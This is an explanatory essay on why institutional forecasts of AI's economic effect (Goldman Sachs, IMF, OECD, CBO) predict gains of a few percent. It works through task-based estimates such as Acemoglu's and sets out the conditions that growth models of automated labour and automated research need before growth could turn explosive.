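# Why bank, central bank and IMF forecasts of AI leave out explosive growth

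## What the institutions forecast and what explosive growth would mean

Since generative AI came into wide use in 2023, most professional economic forecasters have estimated how much it will add to output. Investment banks such as Goldman Sachs make these estimates for their clients. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) make them for governments, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) makes them for central banks. Central banks also make their own, because their interest rate decisions are partly based on potential growth, the rate at which an economy can grow without raising inflation. Budget offices make them because tax revenue and public debt depend on growth. Most of the estimated gains are a few percent of output over a decade.

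The general outlooks from these bodies fall in the same range. In October 2026 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent that year and 3.4 percent the next, after 3.5 percent in 2025. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reported that the forecast rested partly on an assumption that the boom in AI demand would moderate. At the same meetings the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami" and said it would touch around 40 percent of jobs over time. A two-year outlook would show little of such a slow effect, so the longer projections are more informative. The US Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036.

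That figure already has AI in it. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, give the size of CBO's allowance: 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over the coming decade. (The percentage point, or pp, is the unit for differences between rates. Growth that rises from 2 to 2.5 percent has risen by 0.5 pp.)

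Tenths of a percentage point matter to the people who use these forecasts. CBO's forecast is mainly an input to ten-year budget projections and the analysis of bills (Betz 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*). Dynan and her co-authors estimate that another 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year would leave federal debt lower by 39 percent of GDP after three decades, about half of the rise that CBO projects. People who write budgets therefore have good reason to debate whether the figure is 0.1 or 0.5, but both are far below the 30 percent growth that would count as explosive.

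### What the numbers measure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. RAND, the research institute, treats labour productivity growth as the sum of three parts: better-qualified workers, more capital per worker, and growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Economists usually interpret TFP growth as better technology and organisation.

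Forecasts of TFP growth therefore measure something different from forecasts of labour productivity or GDP growth, even when both are given in percentage points a year. In one scenario, for example, Dynan and colleagues add 0.5 pp to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector. That sector is about three-quarters of the US economy, so the direct effect on GDP growth is only 0.38 pp. But higher productivity also draws in investment, and with that included GDP is about 5 percent higher after ten years, or close to 0.5 pp of extra growth a year.

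How long a gain lasts matters more. A level effect is a one-time rise in output. Growth is faster while the technology spreads, then returns to its old rate, and the economy stays richer. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) models a gain of 7 percent over ten years as a level effect, with world growth at 2.74 percent instead of 2.07 percent through 2035 and back at 2.07 percent from 2036.

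In 2023, the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek compared AI's effect on the level of productivity with its effect on productivity growth. Their figures appear in the economist Tom Cunningham's compilation, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). With productivity growing at 1.5 percent a year, output per worker rises by about a third in twenty years. A level effect of 18 percent brings the rise to a little under 60 percent. If AI also speeds up innovation, adding one percentage point of growth every year, output per worker nearly doubles. This extra growth comes through the research channel, in which AI raises growth by producing new ideas and technology, including better AI. Over twenty years the research channel adds about as much as the level effect, and over forty it would add much more.

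Forecasters also distinguish a baseline from a scenario. The baseline is the central projection on which an institution's other figures rest. CBO (2026), for example, aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. A scenario starts from a stated assumption that departs from the baseline, and it usually comes without a probability. Oxford Economics' *AI macroeconomic impact modelling* puts world growth in the 2030s at 2.4 percent in the baseline and close to 3 percent in a scenario called AI Breakthrough, with the uplift fading as adoption nears saturation. The scenario shows what follows if adoption is fast, but not how likely fast adoption is. A baseline doesn't show the probability of explosive growth either, because a forecaster who gave it a one-in-ten chance could publish much the same middle-of-the-range figure as one who gave it no chance.

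### Ten years of compounding

An economy that grows at an annual rate g for ten years multiplies its output by (1 + g)^10. For the United States, 2 percent is a fair starting value for g. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that government agencies and private forecasters typically use a baseline of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

| Annual growth | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Compared with 2 percent growth | Years to double |
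|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.22 | | 35 |
| 2.5 percent (+0.5 pp) | 1.28 | 5 percent higher | 28 |
| 3.5 percent (+1.5 pp) | 1.41 | 16 percent higher | 20 |
| 10 percent | 2.59 | 2.1 times as high | 7.3 |
| 18 percent | 5.23 | 4.3 times as high | 4.2 |
| 30 percent | 13.8 | 11.3 times as high | 2.6 |

Goldman Sachs' estimate of 1.5 percentage points belongs in the third row. A decade like that would be very good but still recognisable. The last row describes a different kind of world, in which output grows almost fourteenfold in ten years. At 2 percent growth, that would take about 130 years.

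Fixed borders make it easier to judge what a forecast leaves out, and three bands are enough.

The *historical band* covers growth of up to about 5 percent a year, sustained over a decade. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that output per head in the leading economies has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1900. Population growth adds to that figure. Davidson counts even a rise to 4 percent as part of the "standard story" of growth. In the expert survey he cites, every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that world growth per head would average less than 5 percent to 2100. The 5 percent limit is still a judgement. The United States grew faster than that for several years as it left the Depression and armed for the Second World War, though largely by putting idle workers and factories back to work.

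The *middle band* lies between that border and 30 percent. Countries have grown this fast before. China came close to 10 percent for long stretches, and one of the debaters in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* points out that double-digit growth has happened many times. But this was catch-up growth, in countries that could copy machines and methods already in use elsewhere. No leading economy has sustained such a rate, since it has nobody to copy from.

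*Explosive growth* starts at 30 percent a year, the threshold Davidson sets for world output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a looser threshold, an order of magnitude above what is typical in today's frontier economies. A tenfold increase would bring a world growth rate of 3 percent up to Davidson's threshold, but would bring a frontier rate of 2 percent only to 20 percent. A scenario with 18 percent growth can therefore count as roughly tenfold growth and still fall in the middle band.

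No recorded rate of world economic growth comes near 30 percent a year. Davidson replies that the same objection would have been wrong in the past, because growth of 0.3 percent a year around 1400 was higher than any earlier rate, and so was 3 percent around 1900. This is a good reason not to rule out explosive growth but a weak reason to expect it, and Davidson himself considers it plausible by 2100 but far from certain. *Explosive Growth from AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, puts the odds for this century at about even.

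People at AI companies tend to talk about growth in the upper two bands. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects some of their statements. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, which falls in the middle band. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner's figure of 30 percent or more is in the explosive band, as are the "economic doublings" that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for in the 2030s.

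The bands also connect growth forecasts to when transformative AI will arrive. The term usually means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by doing most of the work that people now do. Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead defined it as AI that raises world economic growth to roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. Davidson notes that, on this definition, strong grounds for expecting 3 percent growth until 2100 would rule out transformative AI before then. A ten-year forecast of 3 percent growth would rule it out for ten years at most, and only if the forecasters had considered transformative AI and had grounds for leaving it out.

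### Two attempts at a common scale

The November 2025 version of Cunningham's compilation lists fourteen estimates published since March 2023 and gives each a figure for "annual excess growth", meaning growth beyond what would have happened anyway. Twelve of the figures range from 0.07 percentage points, from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, to 2.8 percentage points. The other two are 18 percentage points, from Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 percentage points, from an Epoch AI model called GATE.

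Most of the twelve are task-based estimates. They start from exposure, the share of tasks or jobs that AI could perform or speed up, and multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the saving on each. The two high figures come from models in which machines eventually take over most or all tasks. Whether growth can explode in such models depends a good deal on bottlenecks, which are tasks or inputs that AI cannot supply and that limit total output.

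Cunningham's column of forecasts mixes productivity growth with output growth. The BIS assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 pp a year for a decade, the same figure as Goldman Sachs', and in its model output ended up almost 30 percent higher. Cunningham lists Goldman Sachs at 1.5 and the BIS at 2.5, roughly the annual rate implied by that output gain, so the two appear a full point apart despite having the same productivity figure. The two figures are also not independent, since the BIS drew its assumption partly from Goldman Sachs.

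The OECD's entries are also misleading, because they use different measures and so make its estimate look as if it roughly doubled in half a year. The 2024 estimate for the United States, 0.25 to 0.6, is for TFP, while the 2025 estimate for the G7 countries, 0.4 to 1.3, is for labour productivity. The 2024 range for labour productivity was already 0.4 to 0.9, so only the top of the range rose.

The estimates at the upper end are even less comparable. The 2.8 for Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek matches their 18 percent level effect divided by ten, plus their 1 pp growth effect. Only the growth effect continues after the first decade. The 18 and 30 percent growth figures are total rates, which include growth that would have happened anyway. They also depend on a model's settings. GATE reaches 30 percent growth by 2035, which implies much less output than 30 percent growth in every year until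 then. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not predict average growth of 30 percent in the United States over the next ten years.

In May 2026, Anton Shenk, a researcher at RAND, published *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* in the magazine AI Frontiers. Shenk (2026) charts nine sets of estimates as paths of US GDP from 2026 to 2035. According to a note under the chart, he took the middle of any range, added 2 percent baseline growth where a source reported only the additional growth, and applied the result to US GDP whatever economy the source had modelled. The chart therefore applies Epoch AI's estimates for the whole world and McKinsey's for 47 countries to the US alone.

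Adding the 2 percent probably makes the modest paths on the chart a little too high. In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani warn that simply adding an AI boost to the current trend would count some gains twice, because information technology has been the main driver of productivity growth for decades and is already part of the trend.

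The headline gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035 is hard to reconstruct. CBO (2026) puts federal revenue in 2026 at $5.6 trillion, or 17.5 percent of GDP, which implies GDP of about $32 trillion. Ten years of 30 percent growth would raise annual GDP to about $440 trillion, well under a quadrillion, while the gap summed over all ten years would be about $1.4 quadrillion. Shenk also describes Korinek's 18 percent as 25 times Acemoglu's 0.71 percent, but Korinek's figure is an annual rate and Acemoglu's is a total gain over ten years. As annual rates, they differ by a factor of about 250.

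Other compilers report different figures for the same papers. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), from an investment firm, lists the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel at 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year, while Cunningham gives 0.68 to 1.3. It lists Baily and his co-authors at a peak of 0.5, while Cunningham gives 2.8. Compilations like these are useful only for orders of magnitude.

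The orders of magnitude are still clear. The highest institutional entry in Cunningham's table is the BIS's 2.5 percentage points, which added to a 2 percent baseline gives 4.5 percent growth, still within the historical range. The table's 2.8 entry would give 4.8 percent, and the next entry above it is 18.

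## How task-based estimates arrive at a few percent

Most of the smaller estimates in Cunningham's table are task-based. Each is a product of fractions, so it is small unless all the fractions are large. Suppose AI could do half of all tasks, firms used it for half of those, and it saved half the cost each time. The gain would be 12.5 percent, or about 1.2 percentage points a year over ten years.

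### Hulten's theorem

The justification for multiplying is a result in growth accounting that carries the name of the economist Charles Hulten. When one activity becomes slightly more productive, the productivity of the whole economy rises by that improvement times the activity's share of GDP. With s for the shares and c for the cost savings:

ΔTFP / TFP ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

Forecasters of AI usually shorten the sum to an average:

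TFP gain ≈ GDP share of the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping takes up $5 of every $100 of GDP, and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper. The same bookkeeping now costs $4, which leaves $1 to spend on something else, so TFP is about 1 percent higher.

For a small change, the theorem lets the forecaster ignore everything else. Firms will buy more bookkeeping as it gets cheaper, some bookkeepers will change jobs, and prices will shift. But if labour and capital were already where they were most valuable, moving a little of them gains or loses almost nothing. The forecaster therefore needs only today's shares, which are in the national accounts, and no theory of how the economy will reorganise. According to *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the result holds as long as AI works by cutting costs or raising productivity in individual tasks.

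### Acemoglu's calculation

*The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), retraces Acemoglu's inputs. Acemoglu starts from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how far language models could speed up the work in each occupation. He treats work as unexposed if AI affects half of its activities or fewer. The remaining work accounts for 20 percent of all wages, which he uses as the exposed share of the economy.

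Acemoglu assumes that firms can profitably automate only 23 percent of exposed work within ten years. The figure comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. Since exposed work makes up 20 percent of the economy, the share that gets automated is 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent.

AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost on these tasks. This is roughly the average of the results of two experiments. Customer service agents handled 15 percent more cases an hour in one, and professionals finished writing tasks in 40 percent less time in the other.

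Labour is only part of what a task costs, however. Cerutti and colleagues leave this step out of their summary, and the inputs they list, 4.6 percent and 27 percent, multiply to 1.2 percent instead of the 0.7 percent they report. The missing factor is labour's share of the cost, about 57 percent, which turns a saving of 27 percent on labour into one of 15 percent overall. The whole calculation is:

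0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

This is the 0.71 percent in the abstract of the April 2024 draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes. With a labour share of 53 percent, the saving per task would be 14 percent and the total would be 0.66 percent. Both totals work out to the 0.07 percentage points a year in Cunningham's table.

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate is probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. When he allows for such tasks, his total falls below 0.53 percent.

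The 23 percent is the weakest of the four inputs. It describes systems that interpret images, and there is no particular reason it should hold for language models. Other forecasters have reused it anyway. Cunningham finds it in the estimate of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and in an IMF paper on Europe. The OECD's estimate also uses it as the low adoption rate. When these forecasts agree, it is partly because they share this input.

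### The same steps in three other estimates

Goldman Sachs published its estimate in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), a year before Acemoglu's draft. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues used O*NET, a database that describes the work done in more than 900 US occupations. They judged that generative AI could do 13 of the database's 39 kinds of work activity, up to difficulty 4 on a scale of 7. That limit includes working out the interest cost of financing a new building but excludes analysing the cost of medical care across all US hospitals, which is level 6. They also assumed that AI could not automate occupations in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical work. On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of US work tasks.

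Hatzius and colleagues then depart from Acemoglu's method by sorting workers by how much of their job is exposed. In their estimate, AI replaces the 7 percent whose jobs are at least half exposed, helps another 63 percent, and does not affect the other 30 percent. For the workers AI helps, they took the gain from studies of firms that had adopted AI, where productivity typically grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. Most of the displaced workers find new jobs that are slightly less productive. Altogether, labour productivity grows about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years, or 1.2 points faster without any displacement. Most of the estimate therefore comes from the firm studies, which date from 2019 to 2022 and so describe AI from before ChatGPT.

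Comparing this with Acemoglu's figure requires converting labour productivity growth to TFP growth. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) puts the Goldman Sachs estimate at about 1 percentage point of productivity growth a year, which is equivalent to 1.5 points of labour productivity growth if capital earns a third of income. That adds up to about 10 percent over the decade. Goldman Sachs starts its ten years when roughly half of businesses have adopted AI, and makes no further deduction for exposed tasks that firms don't use it for. If the 10 percent gain comes from a quarter of all tasks, the implied saving is about 40 percent of each task's total cost, well over twice Acemoglu's figure.

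The OECD stays closer to Acemoglu. Its estimate comes from the 2024 working paper *Miracle or Myth*, and Filippucci, Gal and Schief set out the steps in a 2025 presentation with the same title. They calculate each sector's productivity gain by multiplying a 30 percent gain per task by the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share of firms that adopt it within ten years. For adoption they use 23 percent in a slow case and 40 percent in a fast one, guided by how quickly electricity, computers and the internet spread. They then combine the sector results using a model of how sectors buy from one another. The working paper's estimate for the United States is a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, or roughly 2.5 to 6 percent over the decade.

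The OECD's 30 percent gain has about twice the effect of Acemoglu's 27 percent. Acemoglu applies his figure only to labour cost, while the OECD model combines labour and capital into a single input, so its gain applies to the whole cost of the task.

A more technical choice instead lowers the estimates. In the *Supplemental Appendix* to their 2026 article, Filippucci and colleagues review seven experiments and similar studies, with an average gain of 37 percent, or 31 percent without the studies of coding. Some measured time saved and others extra output, and earlier papers treated the two as equal. They are close when the gain is small, but somebody who finishes a task in 40 percent less time can do 67 percent more tasks in a day, and a programmer who saves 56 percent of the time can do 126 percent more. When every result is converted to extra output, the average without coding rises from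 31 to 41 percent. Filippucci and colleagues still use 30 percent, which they call relatively conservative.

Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF started from simulations for the United Kingdom rather than building their estimate task by task. In those simulations, AI raises TFP by between 1.3 and 3.4 percent over ten years. They rescaled these figures for each region by its exposure to AI and its readiness to use it, which gives 1.5 percent for the United States in a low case and 4.3 percent in a high one. World TFP rises by 0.8 percent in the low case and 2.4 percent in the high one. Once firms have invested in response, world GDP rises by 1.3 percent and nearly 4 percent, respectively.

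Two of the inputs tie these results to the past. The simulations assume that labour's share of income will fall as fast as it did during earlier automation, so they base the amount of work AI displaces on what earlier machines displaced. The exposure measure is also relative. A job counts as highly exposed if its score is above the median for all occupations, so about half of occupations are highly exposed however capable AI becomes.

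### Which input explains each gap

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework, changed only the inputs, and got almost ten times his result. Cerutti and colleagues also report these inputs. In the table, an asterisk marks a figure worked backwards from the published result. All savings are shares of a task's total cost.

| Estimate for the United States | Tasks exposed | Exposed tasks that AI takes on | Share of economy affected | Saving per task | TFP gain over ten years |
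|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 4.6% | 15% | 0.7% |
| IMF, low (Cerutti and colleagues) | | | 10%* | 15%* | 1.5% |
| OECD, low (Filippucci and colleagues) | 36%* | 23% | 8%* | 30% | 2.5% |
| IMF, high | | | 28%* | 15%* | 4.3% |
| OECD, high | 50%* | 40% | 20%* | 30% | 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 30% | 23% | 6.8% |
| Goldman Sachs (Hatzius and colleagues) | 25% | 100% | 25% | 40%* | 10%* |

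The OECD exposure figures are approximate because they include whatever the OECD's model adds when one sector's savings make another sector's supplies cheaper. The IMF rows use Acemoglu's figure for the saving, because Cerutti and colleagues describe the two approaches as assuming similar savings on labour.

Goldman Sachs's estimate is about 14 times Acemoglu's, mainly because it assumes wider adoption. Counting all exposed tasks instead of 23 percent of them multiplies the result by more than four, and assuming a larger saving multiplies it by another 2.6. Higher exposure, which gets most of the press attention, raises it by only a quarter.

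Acemoglu and the OECD's low case both use an adoption rate of 23 percent, but the OECD's total is three and a half times as high because it has nearly twice the exposure and twice the saving. Faster adoption explains most of the further increase in the OECD's high case. The rest comes from what the OECD calls "expanded AI capabilities", which means additional software on top of the language models, not more intelligent models.

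Aghion and Bunel use a different figure from Acemoglu for every input. The difference in exposure matters most, as they put it at 60 percent and he puts it at 20. They also assume a 40 percent saving on labour, against his 27. Their estimates range from 0.7 to 12.4 percent over the decade. The low end matches Acemoglu's estimate, and the high end is above Goldman Sachs'.

The forecasters disagree more about how many tasks AI will reach in ten years than about how much it helps with each one. In the World Bank's survey of US studies, the share of tasks that become more productive ranges from 5 to 15 percent. Acemoglu's 4.6 percent is at the bottom of that range, and Aghion and Bunel's 30 percent is twice the top.

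### Why better inputs would not produce explosive growth

Raising the inputs to reflect far more capable AI does not bring these estimates to explosive growth. Suppose that AI can do every task, that every firm uses it, and that each task then costs nothing. Output would have no limit, but Acemoglu's formula gives 1 × 1 × 1, a TFP gain of 100 percent. Productivity doubles in ten years, which adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth. Higher productivity also attracts investment. Aghion and Bunel allow for this with a multiplier of 1.5, which raises the addition to about 11 points. With a 2 percent baseline, growth is about 13 percent a year, which is in the middle band and well below 30 percent.

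The formula holds only for small changes. If AI cut the cost of every task by 91 percent, the formula would give a gain of 91 percent, but the same labour and capital would produce about eleven times as much, enough for ten years of explosive growth.

Computer manufacturing shows the same problem in real data. According to Filippucci and colleagues, TFP in the US computer and electronics industry rose by around 800 percent between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent. That rise in productivity implies an 89 percent fall in unit costs. Multiplying the fall in costs by the initial share gives a gain of 2 percent for the whole economy, while multiplying the rise in productivity by the same share gives almost 18 percent. Both calculations are versions of the same approximation and would agree almost exactly for a 1 percent improvement. Updating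 the share every year as it falls gives a little over 4 percent.

The OECD's version has no such ceiling, because it expresses the gain on each task as extra output, which can be any number. A forecaster could enter a gain of 1,000 percent on every task and get explosive growth for a decade, but that would assume the result, since the method doesn't explain where such a gain would come from. The approximation also wouldn't be useful for gains that large.

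Hulten's theorem can accommodate explosive growth if forecasters measure the shares and cost savings again each month. An economy growing at 30 percent a year grows by about 2.2 percent a month, which is small enough for the theorem to work. A ten-year forecast applies the theorem only once, using shares from the start of the decade.

The list of tasks is fixed too. O*NET describes work that people are paid to do now, and the estimates count what AI saves on it. If a company replaced ten analysts with AI and then found it worth running the equivalent of ten thousand, the formula would count only the saving on the ten. The estimates also omit new products, which Penn Wharton explicitly excludes along with improvements in quality. Most of the estimates leave out physical work, although the OECD tried a scenario with robots and found larger gains. The method also does not include the research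 channel.

Above all, the gain is a level effect. The World Bank notes that most US studies assume a one-time boost that takes about a decade. The annual figure is that total divided by the number of years, so it depends on how long the forecaster thinks adoption will take. Hatzius and colleagues find that the annual boost is half as large if the same gains take twenty years instead of ten, and a third as large if they take thirty. Penn Wharton estimates, by Cunningham's account, that AI raises US output by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The forty years after 2035 add about 2 percent. By 2075 AI has reached all the tasks on the list that are worth automating, and the calculation includes nothing that would make growth continue.

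### The case for the method

None of this matters for a ten-year forecast in which the changes are small. With Acemoglu's inputs, a saving of about 15 percent on 4.6 percent of the economy, the approximate formula gives 0.71 percent, and an exact calculation changes only the third decimal place.

The inputs are also based on evidence. Researchers have run randomised trials to measure how much AI saves on a task. Wages by occupation are public, and statistical agencies survey firms about whether they use AI. A critic can replace one number and see how the estimate changes, as Aghion and Bunel did. That is much harder with a model of full automation, because nobody has yet been able to observe its key inputs.

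A fixed task list causes less error in a ten-year forecast than in a century-long one. Hatzius and colleagues cite research by David Autor and co-authors, who found that 60 percent of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. At a steady pace, that is about a tenth of jobs per decade, which is slow enough for a fixed list to work over ten years unless AI speeds up the turnover.

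Past technologies also took time to show gains. Productivity growth picked up about twenty years after the electric motor and the personal computer were introduced, and the annual rate then rose by about 1.5 percentage points, the same as Goldman Sachs' estimate for AI. For TFP alone, Cerutti and colleagues cite a smaller gain of 0.47 percentage points a year from information technology in the United States from 1995 to 2006, close to their high case. The estimated savings may also be too high. The World Bank points out that fewer than one in five US firms use AI, and that early adopters may gain more than those that follow.

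These are good arguments for the method as an account of how AI of a known ability spreads through the economy, but they are weaker as a defence of the forecasts. Although the inputs can be measured, the forecasts still differ widely, and one framework has produced totals of both 0.7 and 6.8 percent. The measurements are also old. The latest of the seven studies behind the OECD's 30 percent ended in December 2023, and the data for the customer service study date from 2020 and 2021. A forecast to 2034 that uses these savings assumes that AI will help with a task about as much in 2034 as it did in these studies.

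Some of the forecasts cover less than ten years. The IMF paper on Europe uses Acemoglu's framework but stops after five years, because its authors do not think the framework captures longer-term, transformational effects. Filippucci and colleagues end their presentation by remarking that sustained productivity growth depends critically on whether AI boosts innovation, an effect their estimate leaves out.

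Ten years was a short time in the history of electricity. Whether it is a short time for AI depends on how fast AI improves, which the method does not estimate. Someone who expected AI to do most work by 2035 could not enter that forecast into the formula as a measurement, because there is nothing to measure yet.

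## What a growth model needs before it can produce explosive growth

Economists need a growth model to work out what would happen if AI did most work. It tracks how each year's output becomes the next year's machines, workers and ideas, so that gains can lead to further gains. Task-based estimates leave out this step, so even very large inputs produced only a one-time rise.

In most growth models, labour limits the feedback because a country can turn extra output into more machines but not into more workers. Davidson attributes the acceleration of growth over the past 10,000 years partly to population, which used to grow along with output. More food meant more people, who produced more and had more ideas. This feedback ended around 1900, as richer families had fewer children. Machines that could do people's work would restart it.

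*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) brings the theory into one framework and treats the automation of production separately from the automation of research, which has quite different requirements for explosive growth.

### Machines that replace labour

Let K be the capital stock, Y annual output, s the share of output that people save and invest, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. Then:

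growth of capital = s × (Y/K) − d

This holds in any economy. Suppose people save 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out, and each dollar of capital comes with 33 cents of output a year:

0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.0325

That is growth of about 3 percent, and the inputs are close to those of the world economy. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on Epoch AI's model, cites a world saving rate of 27 percent and depreciation of 6 percent. With output of $100 trillion and growth of 3 percent, those rates imply a capital stock of $300 trillion, three times output.

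No country today can grow for long through investment alone, because output per unit of capital (Y/K) falls when machines multiply faster than workers. With the paper's default settings, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 27 percent. But if machines can do all the work, doubling the number of machines doubles output, and Y/K stays constant. Trammell and Korinek write this case as Y = AK + BL, where L is human labour and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As machines accumulate, labour's share of income falls towards zero and growth approaches sA − d, where s is the share of output invested and d is the depreciation rate.

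Replacing labour therefore stops growth from fading, but does not by itself make it fast. If A is 0.33, a fully automated economy grows at 3 percent. Explosive growth needs something like this:

0.25 × 1.4 − 0.05 = 0.30

A dollar of capital, averaged over chips, robots, buildings and power plants, would have to produce $1.40 of output a year, more than four times as much as now. If people saved 40 percent of their income, the requirement would fall to about 88 cents. But higher saving would not be enough alone. At today's 33 cents, even an economy that reinvested all its output would grow at only 28 percent.

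If ordinary technical progress raised A by 1 percent a year, A would take about 145 years to go from 0.33 to 1.4. Trammell and Korinek show that growth keeps accelerating as long as A keeps rising, but for explosive growth to come soon after full automation, machine workers would have to be cheap from the start or become cheap quickly.

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, contains an estimate of how cheap. In their model, investors can buy either ordinary capital or AI workers, at c dollars per worker. Labour, human or artificial, has a weight of 0.7 in production. With technology standing still, growth reaches 30 percent if:

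c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They set c to the cost of enough computing hardware to match a human brain. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess is that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and hardware that fast costs $15,000 at the prices in the review. The required saving rate is then 20 percent, which is normal for a Western country. Since the formula treats depreciation as negligible, it implies $1.50 of output for each dollar of capital, close to the $1.40 above.

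The result depends heavily on c. Carlsmith's higher estimates for the brain are around 10^16 operations a second, which would raise the cost to $150,000 and require people to save all their income. The hardware price is also uncertain. The *GATE* paper gives the same Nvidia chip half as much computing per dollar, which doubles the cost per worker and raises the required saving rate to about a third. The $15,000 also doesn't include a body. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an industrial welding robot at around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the formula would require a saving rate of 83 percent. Depreciation raises the required rate too. If chips and machines lost 30 percent of their value each year, the saving rate would have to double to 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

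Falling prices work in the other direction. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years, so a tenfold fall would take about eight years. Better software could lower the cost of AI workers further. In their model, a tenfold fall in that cost raises output per dollar of capital fivefold. So this argument depends less on growth theory than on the price of a machine that can do any job, including physical ones.

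More workers also do not automatically make anyone richer. If a country's population doubles, output may double while income per person stays the same. AI workers would have to raise what each human consumes, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would be much harder if AI could not speed up research. They reply that output would still have a lot of room to rise, because giving everyone the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply GDP many times with no new technology.

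Natural resources are another possible limit, since nobody can build more land. Trammell and Korinek note that resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and they use this share to calculate long-run growth:

long-run growth = TFP growth ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

With TFP growing at 1 percent a year and a capital share of 33 percent, output grows at 1.5 percent in the long run. If automation raises the capital share to 95 percent, leaving 5 percent for resources, long-run growth rises to 20 percent. That is more than a tenfold acceleration but still in the middle band. If the resource share were 10 percent, output would grow at 10 percent. The economy with a 95 percent capital share would also take about eighty years to reach even 10 percent growth, starting from today's Y/K and with the saving and depreciation rates used above.

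### AI that does research

In the standard model of research, the growth of technology depends on two things: how much research people do, and how far technology has already advanced. With R for research input, A now standing for the level of technology, and c for a constant:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much technological progress speeds up when research effort increases. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5, for example, the same research effort produces half the growth rate once technology is four times as advanced.

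As long as people do the research, R can grow only about as fast as the population over the long run. AI changes this because its research capacity can grow with technology itself. If a software improvement halves the computing that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Across the whole economy, better technology raises output, which pays for more research hardware. When R rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

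growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if λ is smaller. For example, if technology improves tenfold, the growth rate rises to about 1.6 times its starting value (10^0.2) when λ − β is 0.2, and falls to about 0.6 times its starting value (10^−0.2) when λ − β is −0.2.

Acceleration can still be very slow. With λ − β at 0.2, technology must improve 100,000-fold before its growth rate rises tenfold. If TFP initially grows at 1 percent a year, that takes about 450 years. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the computing needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. Starting from that rate, the same acceleration takes six and a half years. This is one reason the debate about explosive growth centres on AI software and chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the same equation to software with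 λ − β at 0.39. The growth rate then rises tenfold after software improves about 360-fold, or 8.5 doublings.

### What researchers know about λ and β

Economists usually estimate the ratio λ/β by comparing growth in research effort with growth in productivity. Automating research can accelerate growth on its own only if this ratio is above 1.

| Field | λ/β | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
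| Whole economy | about 1/3 | Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, US data |
| Whole economy, corrected for researcher ability | about 3/5 | Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu |
| AI software | above 1 | Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, from falling computing requirements |
| Chips | about 5 | Growth of chip efficiency and of the industry's research workforce |

The second row corrects for average ability falling as more people become researchers. AI would avoid this problem, since a company could copy its best system.

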